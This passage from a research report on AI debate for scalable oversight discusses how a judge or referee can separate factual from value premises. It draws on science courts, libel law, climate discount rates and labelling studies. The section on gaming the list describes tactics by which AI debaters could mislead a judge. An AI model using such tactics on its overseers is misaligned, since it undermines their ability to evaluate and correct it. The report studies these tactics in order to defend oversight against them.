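The list should raise the detection rate, because the debaters explain a label at length before the word limit applies. If a debater later says "the safe level is 0.5", its opponent only has to point to the first row. A debater also gains less by saving the phrase for the last speech, since the judge already has the agreed wording. How much to penalize a debater for departing from that wording is a separate decision.

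In Mazur's trial, the useful objections came from the opposing experts, and he mostly passed them on. An AI referee should also rely mostly on the opponent's objections, because the opponent has the strongest motive to find fault. The referee's own objections matter most when the debaters agree. Mazur lets shared values stay in the wording, which is reasonable when the contending groups include everyone with a stake in the outcome. Two AI debaters represent nobody, so even if both treat 1 in a million as a scientific standard, the referee should move it to the value premises. A referee built from the same model as the debaters may well also fail to notice that the standard is a value judgment.

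### When debaters cannot refuse to appear

The science court relied on voluntary participation, and the side that was already winning seldom had a reason to take part. Field suggests that procedures without coercive power may suffer for this reason, since defenders of the status quo usually bargain only when they could otherwise lose. Kantrowitz claimed that the threat of a science court alone once brought the parties together to discuss routine X-ray screening of younger women for breast cancer, and that professional societies then changed their advice.

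The designer of an AI debate can refuse to start it until both debaters have submitted a list of factual claims. An AI debater also has no professional reputation to protect, so it has no reason to avoid lending credence to its opponent. This removes the obstacle that ended Mazur's trial.

A debater can still take part without cooperating. It might submit only vague claims, object to everything its opponent proposes, or keep revising until the rounds run out. The designer therefore needs a rule for when the debaters fail to agree. For instance, the referee could choose the wording of a disputed claim and drop any claim that its author has not made testable by the last round. This would give the referee a power that Mazur never had and make the referee's mistakes more harmful.

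Some benefits of the human procedure may be smaller with AI debaters. Mazur found that opposing experts usually disagreed about less than anyone had thought, partly because they had misunderstood each other. Two copies of one model probably start with fewer misunderstandings. Mazur also found that the few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones the available data could not settle. This will not hold for AI debaters, which may dispute a well-supported claim because their assigned side requires it.

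### How debaters could game the list

A debater that wants the judge to ignore a fact can refuse to accept it. The fact then appears among the disputed claims, where the judge may mistake it for a matter of opinion. This is another way to dismiss a fact as a value judgment, and the debater doesn't have to mention values to do it. The referee can make this less effective by summarising the evidence for each disputed claim, so that the judge can tell a real scientific dispute from a tactical one.

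Debaters can also choose which true facts to list. One might submit ten claims about cancer and none about cost. Casper's objection applies here, because deciding which facts are relevant depends partly on values. The opponent will usually list the facts that help its side, but facts that favour a third option may go unlisted unless the referee adds them, and the referee's choice would also depend partly on values.

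A long list may do harm even if every item is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more when they made more factual-sounding claims, and a debater could use the list to add dozens of claims that don't count toward the word limit. Capping the number of claims would limit this and force each debater to decide which facts its case needs.

The debaters might also trade concessions, each accepting a doubtful claim from the other. The judge would then see both claims listed as agreed facts and have little reason to question them. The referee should check the evidence for agreed claims as well as disputed ones.

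Finally, a debater can put a value premise into a true conditional statement. "By the 1-in-a-million standard, the safe level is 0.5" is correct and testable, but a judge who reads it on a list of agreed facts may assume that the standard is settled too. The referee should accept such a claim only if the standard also appears among the value premises.

### Resolving disagreements without a debate

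By 1993, Mazur had concluded that the science court did not need judges, only a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. If the remaining disputes were unanswerable, judges could only say so. A recent experiment with AI systems uses a judge without a debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two AI models answer a question independently, and neither has a side to defend. If their answers differ, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each then reads the other's argument and either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. The instructions draw on methods that human mediators use, but there is no separate mediator.

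The researchers compared this with a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the more accurate model | 64.6% |

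Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But the judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. On average, the method did slightly worse than always trusting the better model, although a judge would not usually know in advance which model was better. With stronger judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about 3 points.

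Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on a wrong answer, and they assume that the models are generally honest. The trap would be harder to notice on a question of policy. Two models might agree on a limit of 0.5 because they both favour caution, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer would adopt that value judgment without seeing it. Every question in the experiment had a known right answer, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

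A designer could still use the method for the factual part of the list and leave the value premises in the debate. When the debaters dispute how dangerous the chemical is, two other models with no assigned side could look for the crux of the dispute and report whether they reach agreement.

An older form of mediation suggests that the list should give the reason for each dispute that remains. Nancy Abrams, who co-wrote a 1977 article recommending mediation over science courts, told Big Think how it works. Two scientists with opposing views write a joint paper setting out where they agree, where they disagree and why. They don't have to agree on who is right, but they do have to agree on why they disagree, and Abrams says that working this out reveals their personal biases. If the debaters in the water case gave different figures for the cancer risk, the same requirement might reveal that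 both had read the same studies and that one had chosen the highest plausible estimate to protect health. The judge would then know that more toxicology would not settle the choice between the two figures, because the debaters disagree about whether it is worse to overestimate the risk or to underestimate it.

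## Testing one premise

A referee who draws up a list of facts, or a judge who reads a debate without one, has to decide what kind of premise each sentence contains. The judge can take the following steps in order:

1. Restate the premise without evaluative words such as "safe", "significant" or "excessive".
2. Ask what observation would make the debater withdraw it.
3. Ask whether someone with the same evidence and opposite values would reject it.
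4. Split a mixed premise into its factual and value parts.
5. If a debater has dismissed a fact as a value judgment, ask whether its conclusion would change if the number doubled.

No published experiment appears to have tried this sequence on the judges of AI debates, but fact-checkers and courts use similar methods.

### Applying the tests to the drinking water

Suppose a debater claims, "Science shows the safe level is 0.5". Without the word "safe", the debater can say only that drinking water containing 0.5 micrograms of the substance per litre for life adds a cancer risk of 1 in a million. That is true, but it doesn't imply a limit, so the judge can tell that a premise is missing. The restatement should mention only quantities, events and causes. The judge shouldn't let the debater replace "safe" with "protective" or "health-based", because those words would hide the same premise.

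Next, the judge asks what observation would make the debater withdraw the claim. The debater might say that it would give up 0.5 if new studies found that each microgram adds a risk of only 0.2 in a million, because the limit would then be 5. This answer shows that the claim is partly factual. But if the existing figure of 2 in a million is right, no study of the chemical could show that 1 in a million is the wrong amount of risk to accept. The debater might change its mind on learning that the limit would cost each household $5,000 a year, but that would be a reason to accept more risk, not evidence that the water was less dangerous. The judge should therefore ask for an observation that would show the premise is false. A debater that can't name one may have worded a factual claim too vaguely, as Marino and Becker did in their first list, so the judge should ask for a more precise version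 before calling it a value premise.

To apply the third test, the judge can imagine two residents who have read the same studies. One would pay almost anything to avoid cancer, and the other is struggling with the water bill. Both have reason to accept that each microgram adds a cancer risk of 2 in a million, but only the first has much reason to accept a ceiling of 1 in a million. The same comparison shows the problem with the other debater's claim that the number of cancers "depends on how cautious you are", since both residents would count ten extra cancers per million people at 5 micrograms. The test is whether their values give them a reason to disagree, not whether they actually would, since people often deny facts that hurt their side.

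The judge can now split the first debater's claim into "each microgram adds a risk of 2 in a million" and "the town should accept a risk of no more than 1 in a million". Together, these give a limit of 0.5. If the two parts didn't imply the original conclusion, the judge would have to look for another hidden premise.

*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a system for finding claims that fact-checkers could verify, similarly has a language model separate the objective information in a sentence from the subjective, extract the factual part and decide whether anyone could verify it. In one example, a politician describes "needed projects" such as widening a highway to six lanes. A fact-checker can find out whether the work is happening, but whether the road needs it is a judgment. Ni and colleagues count the whole sentence as a factual claim because it contains a verifiable fact. That is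 sensible for a fact-checker who wants to know what to look up, but a debate judge needs a label for each part. Otherwise, the judgment that the work is needed will pass as a fact too.

The doubling test applies to the debater who said that the number of cancers depends on caution. Suppose it accepts a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, which gives its limit of 5. If water at that limit caused twenty cancers per million people instead of ten, the same accepted risk would give a limit of 2.5. The debater would have to lower its limit or defend accepting twice the risk, so its case depends on the number it dismissed. If it would keep the limit at 5 whatever the number, its real argument is about something else, such as cost, and the judge can ask for that argument.

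Doubling a number can show that the limit depends on it, but not whether the number is a fact or a value judgment. The accepted risk is a value judgment, and doubling it would also change the limit, from 5 to 10. The judge still needs the earlier questions to tell facts from value judgments.

A designer who gives these tests to an AI judge should also try different wordings, since more detailed instructions can make the judge less accurate. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, found that longer guidelines made GPT-4 better at spotting factual claims in presidential debates but worse at spotting them in governors' speeches.

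### Facts that newspapers called opinions

American newspapers once had a strong incentive to call facts opinions. In a 1974 libel case, the Supreme Court remarked that "there is no such thing as a false idea". Many lower courts took this to mean that nobody could sue over an opinion, so a publisher could escape a lawsuit by persuading a court that an accusation was an opinion. A debater who dismisses the number of cancers as a matter of caution similarly tries to pass off a factual question as a value judgment.

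The courts' term "opinion" is broader than this report's "value premise" because it also covers guesses about facts. "I think the neighbour is an alcoholic" may count as an opinion in court, but in a debate it would be an uncertain factual premise. A debate judge can therefore use some of the courts' methods, but can't rely on the courts' labels to classify premises.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a newspaper column about Bertell Ollman, a Marxist professor whom a committee had nominated to head a politics department at the University of Maryland. The columnists asked whether he meant to use the classroom for "indoctrination". They also quoted an unnamed political scientist as saying that he had "no status within the profession". Ollman sued. Judge Kenneth Starr's lead opinion tried to work out how an average reader would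 take each statement, using four factors:

- whether the words have a precise meaning that most people share
- whether anyone could verify the statement
- what the rest of the article says
- what readers expect from that kind of publication

Starr explained that jurors who cannot verify a statement may decide the case by whether they approve of the statement or of the person who made it. A debate judge who treats a value premise as a factual one could make the same mistake.

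The court ruled that all the statements were protected opinions. It found that "indoctrination" had no settled meaning, since people disagree about when vigorous teaching becomes indoctrination. The remark about Ollman's status was harder to classify, and five of the eleven judges dissented in part. Starr relied on the context, including the column's place on the opinion page and its mention of Ollman's post at a respected university. Judge Robert Bork agreed with the result but admitted that the remark, taken alone, stated a fact about what other people thought of Ollman. He thought a simple division between opinion and fact was too crude for the case.

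In a debate, the remark would count as a factual claim, because a survey of political scientists could have tested it. Starr and Bork wanted to leave room for rough public argument. That is a good reason to limit lawsuits, but it doesn't justify treating a testable claim as opinion when judging a debate.

Six years later, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court took away much of the advantage of calling a factual claim an opinion. Michael Milkovich coached a high school wrestling team in Ohio. After a brawl at a match injured several people, he testified at a hearing of the state athletic association and later in court. A sports columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. Ohio's supreme court had applied the four factors to the same column in a related case. It found that the wording and verifiability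 pointed to a statement of fact, but that the heading "TD Says" and the column's place on the sports page outweighed them.

The Supreme Court reversed the Ohio judgment against Milkovich by seven votes to two and refused to create a blanket exemption for opinion. A person who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones told an untruth, and the words "in my opinion" don't remove that implication. A speaker can be liable for a false fact that an opinion implies. The plaintiff still has to show that the implied fact is provably false, at least when suing the media over a matter of public concern. A court could test whether Milkovich had lied by comparing what he had said on the two occasions. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether he had.

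The Court's example of a protected opinion was that a Mayor Jones "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin". Even this is partly factual, since the mayor either accepts those teachings or doesn't. A debate judge would have to separate the claim that he accepts them from the claim that accepting them is ignorant.

Justice William Brennan dissented, although he agreed with nearly all of the Court's rules. He thought the columnist had shown readers that he was guessing beyond the facts he had, since the column described no testimony from the court hearing and used the word "apparently". Brennan imagined a speaker who says that Jones claims to be 25 but looks 16, that the two have never met before, and that Jones is therefore probably lying. Listeners have all the speaker's evidence, so they can judge the guess for themselves. A judge can do the same when a debater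 sets out all its evidence.

The implied-fact rule works well against a debater who says, "In my view, the number of cancers depends on how cautious you are." The judge can point out that this implies the evidence doesn't support ten cancers per million over any other number, which the studies in the water case show to be false. Adding "in my view" or "reasonable people differ" doesn't make it less false. The judge also doesn't need to know whether the debater believes it. The Supreme Court noted that "I think Jones lied" can be false because the speaker doesn't think so or because Jones didn't lie, and that a libel case ordinarily depends on whether Jones lied.

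Context is much less useful in a debate than in a libel case. Readers of an opinion page expect exaggeration, and a later ruling by the D.C. Courts treated *Ollman*'s view of such columns as still sound after *Milkovich*. But every speech in an AI debate comes from an advocate, so the setting can't help the judge tell whether a premise is a factual claim or a value judgment.

### The discount rate in climate economics

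It is fairly easy to see that the town's accepted cancer risk is a choice once somebody has stated it. The discount rate, which economists use to compare money at different dates, is harder to classify because it looks like a measurement. To find what a future loss is worth today, they divide it by (1 + rate) once for each year:

value today = future loss ÷ (1 + rate)^years

| Discount rate | Value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years |
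|---|---|
| 1.4% | about $249 |
| 4.3% | about $15 |

*Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet*, part of an economics textbook by CORE Econ, attributes these rates to Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern led a 2006 review for the British government that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, favoured modest cuts at first and sharper ones later. If preventing the $1,000 loss cost $100 today, it would be worth paying at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's.

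A standard formula breaks the rate into parts:

r = ρ + αg

Here g is how fast people's consumption grows each year, and α (alpha) reflects how much less an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone richer. The rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's welfare simply because they live later.

Stern expected consumption to grow by 1.3% a year and set α at 1 and ρ at 0.1%, which makes a discount rate of 1.4%. Resources' *Ethics and Discounting Global Warming Damages* gives the same total and the same figures for growth and α. CORE Econ reaches 4.3% for Nordhaus by adding 3% for impatience to the same 1.3%. The 4.3% doesn't appear in Nordhaus's *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006). In that paper, ρ starts at 3% and falls to about 1% over 300 years, and the worked example uses growth of 2%, which makes the total 5%. CORE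 Econ's figure is therefore a fair summary of how the two economists differ, but not a rate that Nordhaus applied to every year.

Stern's defence is openly ethical. He counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they are born, and discounts future benefits for only two reasons: people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, and there is a small chance each year that humanity will die out. The 0.1% allowance for extinction is a mixed premise, because it combines a guess about that chance with the value premise that nothing else justifies giving future people less weight.

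Nordhaus defends a higher rate mainly by arguing that a model of the economy should match how people actually save and what investments earn. If ordinary investments pay well, a society can invest in them first and cut emissions more sharply once it is richer. Nordhaus also argues that Stern's assumptions have implications few people would accept. Applied to the whole economy, they would require the world to cut its consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year, to save more. They would also justify spending about $7 trillion at once to prevent a loss of 0.01% of output each year from 2200 onwards. The people making these sacrifices would be much poorer than those they were helping. On the Stern Review's own growth forecast, average consumption would rise from $7,600 a person to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

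These are serious objections, but several of them are ethical. Whether people on $7,600 should make sacrifices for people on $81,000 is a question about fairness. Broome (2025) argues more generally in *Philosophy protects the climate* that taking values from market preferences is itself an ethical theory. Broome compares economists who miss this to English speakers who think only other people have accents, and adds that even if we should respect people's preferences, today's markets don't include the preferences of people not yet born.

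The five tests help to separate the premise's factual parts from its value judgment. Without the word "worth", the claim that the future loss is worth $15 today becomes "$15 invested at 4.3% will grow to about $1,000 in 100 years". That is arithmetic, and people with opposite values can accept it. It would be a good argument against spending $100 to prevent the loss if somebody would invest the $15 and keep the proceeds for the people who suffer the damage. Whether anybody will do so is a factual question, and we can't answer it from the market rate. If nobody will, using the market rate to decide how much the future loss matters requires a value premise about how much we owe to people who aren't yet alive.

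Stern's time preference also depends on a value premise that people can reasonably reject. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn cite a tradition going back to David Hume in which it is acceptable to give more weight to those closer to us, and suggest that much of the world's public would agree. Stern's premise isn't right just because he labelled it more openly than some of his critics labelled theirs.

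Nordhaus ran what amounts to the doubling test on his own model, which calculates the best price to put on carbon emissions.

| Assumptions | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual ones (ρ starts at 3%, α = 1) | $17.12 |
| ρ lowered to 0.1%, α still 1 | $159 |
| ρ lowered to 0.1%, α raised to 2.25 | $19.55 |

Lowering ρ alone raised the price about ninefold, so the judge should examine it closely. But when Nordhaus also raised α, to fit the model to observed saving and investment returns, the price fell almost back to where it started. A debater who says "if future people count equally, carbon should cost $159" has therefore left out a premise about α. With a higher α, the model still gives future people's welfare almost equal weight, but it gives much less weight to extra money for people who will be rich. α combines the partly factual question of how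 far an extra dollar improves a rich person's life with the value question of how much inequality between generations matters.

The choice of discount rate has affected policy. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, describes how the official US estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide fell from $42 to $7 or less and then rose to $190, with much of the change due to discount rates. It calls the choice of rate "inherently unscientific". That goes a little too far, because growth forecasts and market returns are factual matters, though uncertain ones. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, is sceptical of Stern's low rate but argues that economists are much less sure than they seem about which interest rate to use for climate change.

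Nordhaus could avoid the ethical question by using the model only to predict what countries would do. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, distinguishes five approaches to the discount rate and argues that three of them are partly compatible, so economists who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. In another article, Kelleher explains that Nordhaus's recommended path is meant to be the one countries would choose, given their present preferences, if they could cooperate. That claim is factual, though hard to check. But Nordhaus also calls the policies on that path "economically desirable", which recommends them. *Prescriptivism, risk aversion, and intertemporal substitution in climate economics* proposes a good rule: economists who keep moral reasoning out of their assumptions shouldn't present the results as a policy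 recommendation.

A debate judge can apply the same rule. If a debater says that it took its 4.3% rate from the market and made no ethical judgment, the judge can accept its calculation as a description of what investments earn. But the debater has to state and defend a value premise to conclude that "we should spend no more than $15".

The same problem arises when economists value lives by what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. What people pay is a fact, but poor people pay less because they have less money. According to Broome, when the Environmental Protection Agency uses this method to estimate climate damage, it values an American life at 35 times a Bangladeshi one. Surveys of what people pay can't show that the lives differ in value by that much.

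### Facts that nobody can check

The tests are least reliable when a judge mistakes a claim that nobody can verify for a value judgment. Suppose a resident drinks water at 5 micrograms per litre for life and develops cancer. Whether the water caused the cancer is a factual question, regardless of the resident's values. But if 400 in every million people would get this kind of cancer anyway, and the water adds ten more, nobody can tell which ten cases the water caused. The debater may then have no answer to the question about observations, even though the premise is factual.

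Asking about opposite values works better here, since a cautious person and a bold one have no reason to disagree about what caused the tumour. The judge can also ask for a probability. If the water only adds cases, then on these figures it caused 10 of every 410 cancers of this kind, so there is about a 2.4% chance that it caused this one. The same approach suits many of the trans-scientific questions that regulators face.

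Libel law deals with uncheckable facts differently. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had required people who sue the media over matters of public concern to prove that a statement is false. It accepted that this would protect some speech that is "false, but unprovably so", because the alternative might deter publishers from saying true things. The rule determines who should lose when the evidence can't settle whether a statement is true, and a debate may need a similar rule. But the rule doesn't make an unproven statement a value judgment, and a debate judge who called it one would help the debater who wanted the fact ignored.

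Fact-checkers also have practical reasons to sort claims by whether they can verify them. Ni and colleagues discuss a tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus "to politicize things and scare people" and calling this irresponsible. They classify it as unverifiable, partly because no objective evidence could establish the intention. In a debate, it would be better to separate the two complaints. People's intentions are a matter of fact, even if they are hard to prove, but whether people acted irresponsibly is partly a value judgment.

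Ni and colleagues also observe that a claim becomes easier to verify as it becomes more specific. "MIT is a good university" is hard to check, while "MIT is one of the best universities according to the QS ranking" is easy. But the second claim is easier to check partly because it replaces a judgment about quality with a report of someone else's judgment. The judge can confirm MIT's place in the ranking and still ask whether the ranking measures what makes a university good.

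### Conventions and inseparable words

Some premises are conventions rather than findings or moral choices. For example, researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. No observation could refute the choice of 5%, yet people with opposite values may accept it because it is the usual standard in their field. A judge who relied on the question about observations would call it a value premise, while one who relied on the question about opposite values might call it a fact.

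The 5% threshold for significance is better described as a convention, and it often does no harm. It matters when the answer depends on it. Suppose a district would normally have 10 cases of a rare cancer in a decade. By the usual formula for rare events, chance alone would produce 16 or more cases about 4.9% of the time, and 15 or more about 8.3% of the time. A debater can therefore announce a "significant" excess if there are 16 cases, and its opponent can deny one if there are 15, although the two counts are almost equally worrying.

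The judge can ask for the count and the probability instead of the word "significant", and then check whether the debater's conclusion would still hold at a threshold of 1% or 10%. If it would, the judge doesn't need to question the 5% convention. If it wouldn't, the debater has to explain why 5% is the right standard of proof for this decision, and choosing that standard is the kind of value judgment Cranor described.

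Splitting a premise can fail when one word both describes something and judges it. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "generous" thick concepts, and they disagree about whether anyone can fully separate the description from the judgment. *Ollman* contains two examples. The word "indoctrination" is hard to split into a way of teaching and the judgment that it is bad, because saying which ways of teaching count already requires a view of how teachers ought to treat their students. The court also discussed an earlier case in which an author linked the columnist William F. Buckley Jr. to "fascists". Buckley and the author defined fascism so differently that the judges declined to choose a correct definition.

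In the water debate, a debater might call the town council "reckless" for leaving the limit at 5. The judge can't separate fact from value by splitting this into "the council knew about the risk and did nothing" and "that was wrong", because knowing about a risk and doing nothing isn't always reckless. The risk might have been tiny, or the council might have spent the money on a more urgent danger. Deciding which risks a council may reasonably leave alone requires the same values that the split was supposed to set aside.

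The judge can still ask what the council knew and when, and what else it could have done with the money. If the debater answers with dates, test results and budgets, the judge can check them and then decide whether "reckless" is fair. If the debater has no answer, the implied-fact rule applies, because calling the council reckless implies that the debater knows of something the council did.

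## Whether people or language models should judge the label

A judge can ask the right questions about a premise and still answer them badly. People misclassify even short, plain statements, often in their own party's favour. Language models classify claims about as consistently as people do, but different things mislead them.

### How well people tell facts from opinions

*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) reports a 2019 survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted twelve short statements into fact and opinion. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false. Respondents got 60% right on average, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. Six or fewer correct answers was no better than chance, and 45.7% of respondents scored in that range. If everyone had flipped a coin, about 61% would have.

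| Statement (shortened) | Correct label | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| US health care costs the most per person in the developed world | Fact | 78% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 73% |
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Fact | 70% |
| Illegal immigrants have some constitutional rights | Fact | 54% |
| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | 48% |
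| The Earth is 5,000 to 10,000 years old | Fact (a false one) | 26% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents called the false claim about the Earth's age an opinion. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of them thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. A debater whose factual claim has been refuted could benefit if the judge reasoned the same way. The judge should still treat the claim as refuted, because being wrong doesn't turn it into a value judgment.

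The answer key is debatable in places. It lists as an opinion the statement that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", but economists could test part of that, so it is a mixed premise. Some respondents may have been marked wrong because they noticed this. But that doesn't explain why 30% called Obama's birthplace a matter of opinion. People also seem to treat forecasts, which are factual premises, as opinions. Mettler and Mondak mention an earlier survey in which most respondents gave that label to a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism.

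Many of the errors followed party lines. Mettler and Mondak measured how far people called statements facts when they suited their own side and opinions when they suited the other. On their scale, this partisan error averaged 28.5%, slightly more than accuracy beyond chance, at 26.9%. Both figures are more than double what guessing would produce. The Pew Research Center (2018) had already found that the parties differed by up to 32 percentage points in recognising opinions. For example, 49% of Republicans classed as factual the opinion that illegal immigrants are a very big problem for the country.

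Educated and well-informed respondents made fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones. Recruiting knowledgeable judges will therefore produce more careful labels, but probably not less partisan ones. If several judges are used, their random mistakes tend to cancel out, but their partisan mistakes won't if they all support the same party.

### Whether people believe their own labels

Some of this partisanship may be insincere. A person who dislikes a government may call a favorable statistic an opinion just to show disapproval. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair tested this in four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. One group classified statements as fact or opinion. The other group said whether each statement was accurate, or whether they agreed with it, before classifying it. Having already given their view, they had less reason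 to express it through the label.

The extra question narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, and the change was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap by about 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel, but the rest of the gap appears to be sincere.

Overall accuracy did not improve, however. The extra question made some people more accurate, because they had known the right label but given the wrong one to make a point. But others had given the right label only because it suited their side, and they got it wrong once they stopped using the label to make a point. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and in Israel accuracy sometimes fell.

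A designer can easily borrow the survey's extra question by having human judges record whether they agree with a premise before they label it. This should make their labels less partisan, but not more accurate. The effect might be smaller in a debate, because survey respondents have nothing to gain from a label, while a judge who wants one side to win has a reason to slant the label even after giving an opinion of the premise.

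### A way out of an unwelcome fact

People may also relabel a whole issue when the evidence does not support their position. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) studied 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage. Some read supposed scientific findings that the children of same-sex couples do well, and others read that they do badly. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings contradicted their position, and a matter of fact when the findings supported it.

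Same-sex marriage can reasonably be called a moral issue, because whether the law should allow it depends partly on values. The problem is that people's choice of label depended on which findings they had read. *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications* (Fradera, 2015) reports that participants switched labels for child-rearing as well as for marriage, although how children fare is a factual question whatever the findings are. Similarly, when religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, threatened religion, they put more weight on reasons that nobody could test, such as the impossibility of living morally without God, and less on archaeological evidence.

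A debater who says that the number of cancers "depends on how cautious you are" presents a fact as a value judgment. A judge who wants low water bills can then agree that reasonable people see the matter differently, without having to deny that a limit of 5 micrograms would cause ten cancers per million people. Judges therefore probably notice this kind of mislabelling least often when they dislike the fact, which favours the debater defending the answer they already prefer.

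One precaution is to ask the judge whether the number of extra cancers at 5 micrograms is a factual question before revealing the number, when neither label is more convenient. Another is to remind the judge that evidence can answer the question. In Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, Campbell and Friesen describe an experiment with 179 Americans. They reminded about half of the participants that much of President Obama's policy performance was testable, which reduced the polarisation between supporters' and opponents' ratings of him by about 40%. This doesn't show that either group's ratings became more accurate.

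A judge who already believes something false is harder to correct when a premise mixes factual claims with opinions. In three experiments on gun policy, fact-checks worked less well when the message they addressed combined the two. In the second experiment, how well corrections worked depended on people's ability to tell factual claims from opinions, which suggests that teaching judges the difference could help. But the third experiment traced the problem to motivated reasoning rather than inability, and telling participants how well they had sorted the statements made no detectable difference. An opponent should therefore split a mixed premise before rebutting its factual part, so that the judge can't defend a false claim by pointing to the opinion attached to it.

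### How well language models sort claims

Before researchers used large language models for this job, they trained smaller classifiers to flag subjective sentences in the news. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one from 2023 with an F1 score of 0.78 in English. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Such classifiers can do much worse in unfamiliar languages. In *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025*, Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini (2025) report a score of 0.51 for Greek, which was not among the training languages, and that score took first place. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common. A subjectivity detector might also miss a hidden value premise in any language, since "Science shows the safe level is 0.5" doesn't sound like an opinion.

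*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used GPT-5.1 to classify the core claim of each of 2,262 posts from an online debating forum as one of fact, value or policy. To check the labels, a second model, GLM-5.2, also classified all the posts, and two of the researchers classified a random sample of 100.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The percentages below are estimates that assume everyone used each of the three labels as often as GPT-5.1 did.

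| Labellers compared | Kappa | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.450 | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 and one person | 0.454 | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 and the other person | 0.683 | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 0.751 | 84% |

GPT-5.1 agreed with each person at least as well as the people agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a human labeller but doesn't show that its labels were right, because the people had no agreed answer to compare them with. The two models may agree so often because they learned from similar text.

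The task was also easier than a debate judge's. Each post received one label for its main claim, so nobody had to find a value premise hidden in a factual one. The posters mostly stated their views openly, whereas a trained debater may have learned to disguise a premise. Newer models may sort claims better than GPT-5.1, but they will also face more skilful debaters.

Fact-checkers need the related skill of picking out claims worth checking. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), the best of 12 models reached a kappa of only 0.365 with a human annotator when sorting claims into three classes, and 0.483 when sorting them into two. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Some of this disagreement is about importance. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) point out that whether a claim is worth checking depends on what people consider important, while whether it can be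 checked is a more objective question.

Even that question can require background knowledge. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a tweet saying that Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now. It looks like a specific claim about two people until the reader learns that they are cartoon characters. Li and colleagues gave models short summaries of relevant Wikipedia articles, which improved the models' judgments in several set-ups but not all. An AI judge in the water debate could similarly look up where the 1-in-a-million standard came from. If it found that a regulator had chosen the figure, it would be less likely to accept the number as a scientific result.

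Training a model specifically to label premises may work better than instructing a general one. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 123,722 texts in 16 languages, and the specially trained models were consistently better at picking out claims worth checking. Doing the same for debates would first require thousands of reliably labeled premises, which are hard to get when two careful people agree on only about two-thirds of them.

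Ambiguous claims cause much of the disagreement. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports that annotators tended to agree about clearly factual or clearly subjective claims, and disagreed most often about claims that people could read in different ways. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked models whether documents supported statements. OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4 out of 100 on clear statements and 9.4 on ambiguous ones.

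The second score exaggerates the weakness, because Seo and colleagues found the ambiguous statements partly by looking for cases where other models had disagreed with the official answer. But their human annotators also struggled, agreeing on only 52.4% of the hard cases in the first round. This disagreement is another reason to restate a premise without words like "safe" before labelling it.

### What misleads an AI judge

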